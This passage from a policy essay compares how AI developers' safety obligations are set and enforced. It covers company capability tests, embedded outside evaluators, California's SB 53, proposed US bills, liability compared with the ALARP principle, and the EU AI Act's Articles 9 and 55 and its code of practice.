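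The evidence has come largely from the companies' own tests. In November 2026, Anthropic judged that its model Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the company's higher threshold for biological and chemical weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

Outside evaluators now see more of AI developers' work. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, access much like its own employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each evaluator works within an agreed scope and publishes independently,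 but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Anthropic compares its assessors to the examiners who work inside banks. The assessors have similar access but lack the examiners' power, because bank examiners work for a regulator that can order a bank to change. Anthropic can release a model the day after METR publishes a worrying report about it. But the report could matter later in court, where a developer that had read it would find it very difficult to claim it hadn't known about the danger.

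### Promises and enforceable duties

A company can rewrite a voluntary framework whenever it likes. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, makes such promises partly enforceable. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But the company still writes the framework, so it can limit its obligations under it by promising little. Under the 1974 Act, an employer can't reduce its duty by writing a weaker safety policy.

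Members of the US Congress have proposed going further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three proposals that have not become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

| Proposal | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
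| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies; liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties; possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

A power to block dangerous models works like the upper band of tolerability. It can stop the worst releases, but it doesn't require the developer of a permitted model to take every cheap precaution. The SAFE AI Act's evaluators would be more like bank examiners than METR's staff are, because they would work for the government. Most of the draft act's measures would not start for 18 months.

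Its liability rule might have some of the same effect as ALARP. A developer that had to pay for all the harm its model caused would have a financial reason to take any precaution that cost less than the damages it expected to avoid. That amounts to a disproportion factor of about 1, and the Edwards test requires a higher one. The incentive also disappears for the largest disasters, because a company can't pay out more than it owns.

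| Rule | Test | Who applies it first | Can a court enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 Act, sections 2 and 3 | Everything reasonably practicable | The employer | Yes |
| AI Act, Article 9 | Technical feasibility and acceptable remaining risk | The provider | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Assess and mitigate systemic risks | The developer | Yes; enforcement began in August 2026 |
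| EU code of practice | The company's own criteria for acceptable risk | The developer | Not directly |
| Company frameworks | Capability thresholds and matching safeguards | The developer | In part, in California |
| Embedded assessors | None; they investigate and report | The assessor | Only whatever the contracts provide |
| US proposals | The government could block dangerous models | A new regulator | No; none is law |

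The EU code is voluntary but has some legal weight. The Commission presents it as a practical way to comply with the Act, but only a formally adopted standard would create a presumption that the developer had complied. By October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested a standard for general-purpose models. Until one is adopted, a developer that signs the code and keeps every commitment in it may still have to show that it has done enough to comply with Article 55, which doesn't define how much is enough.
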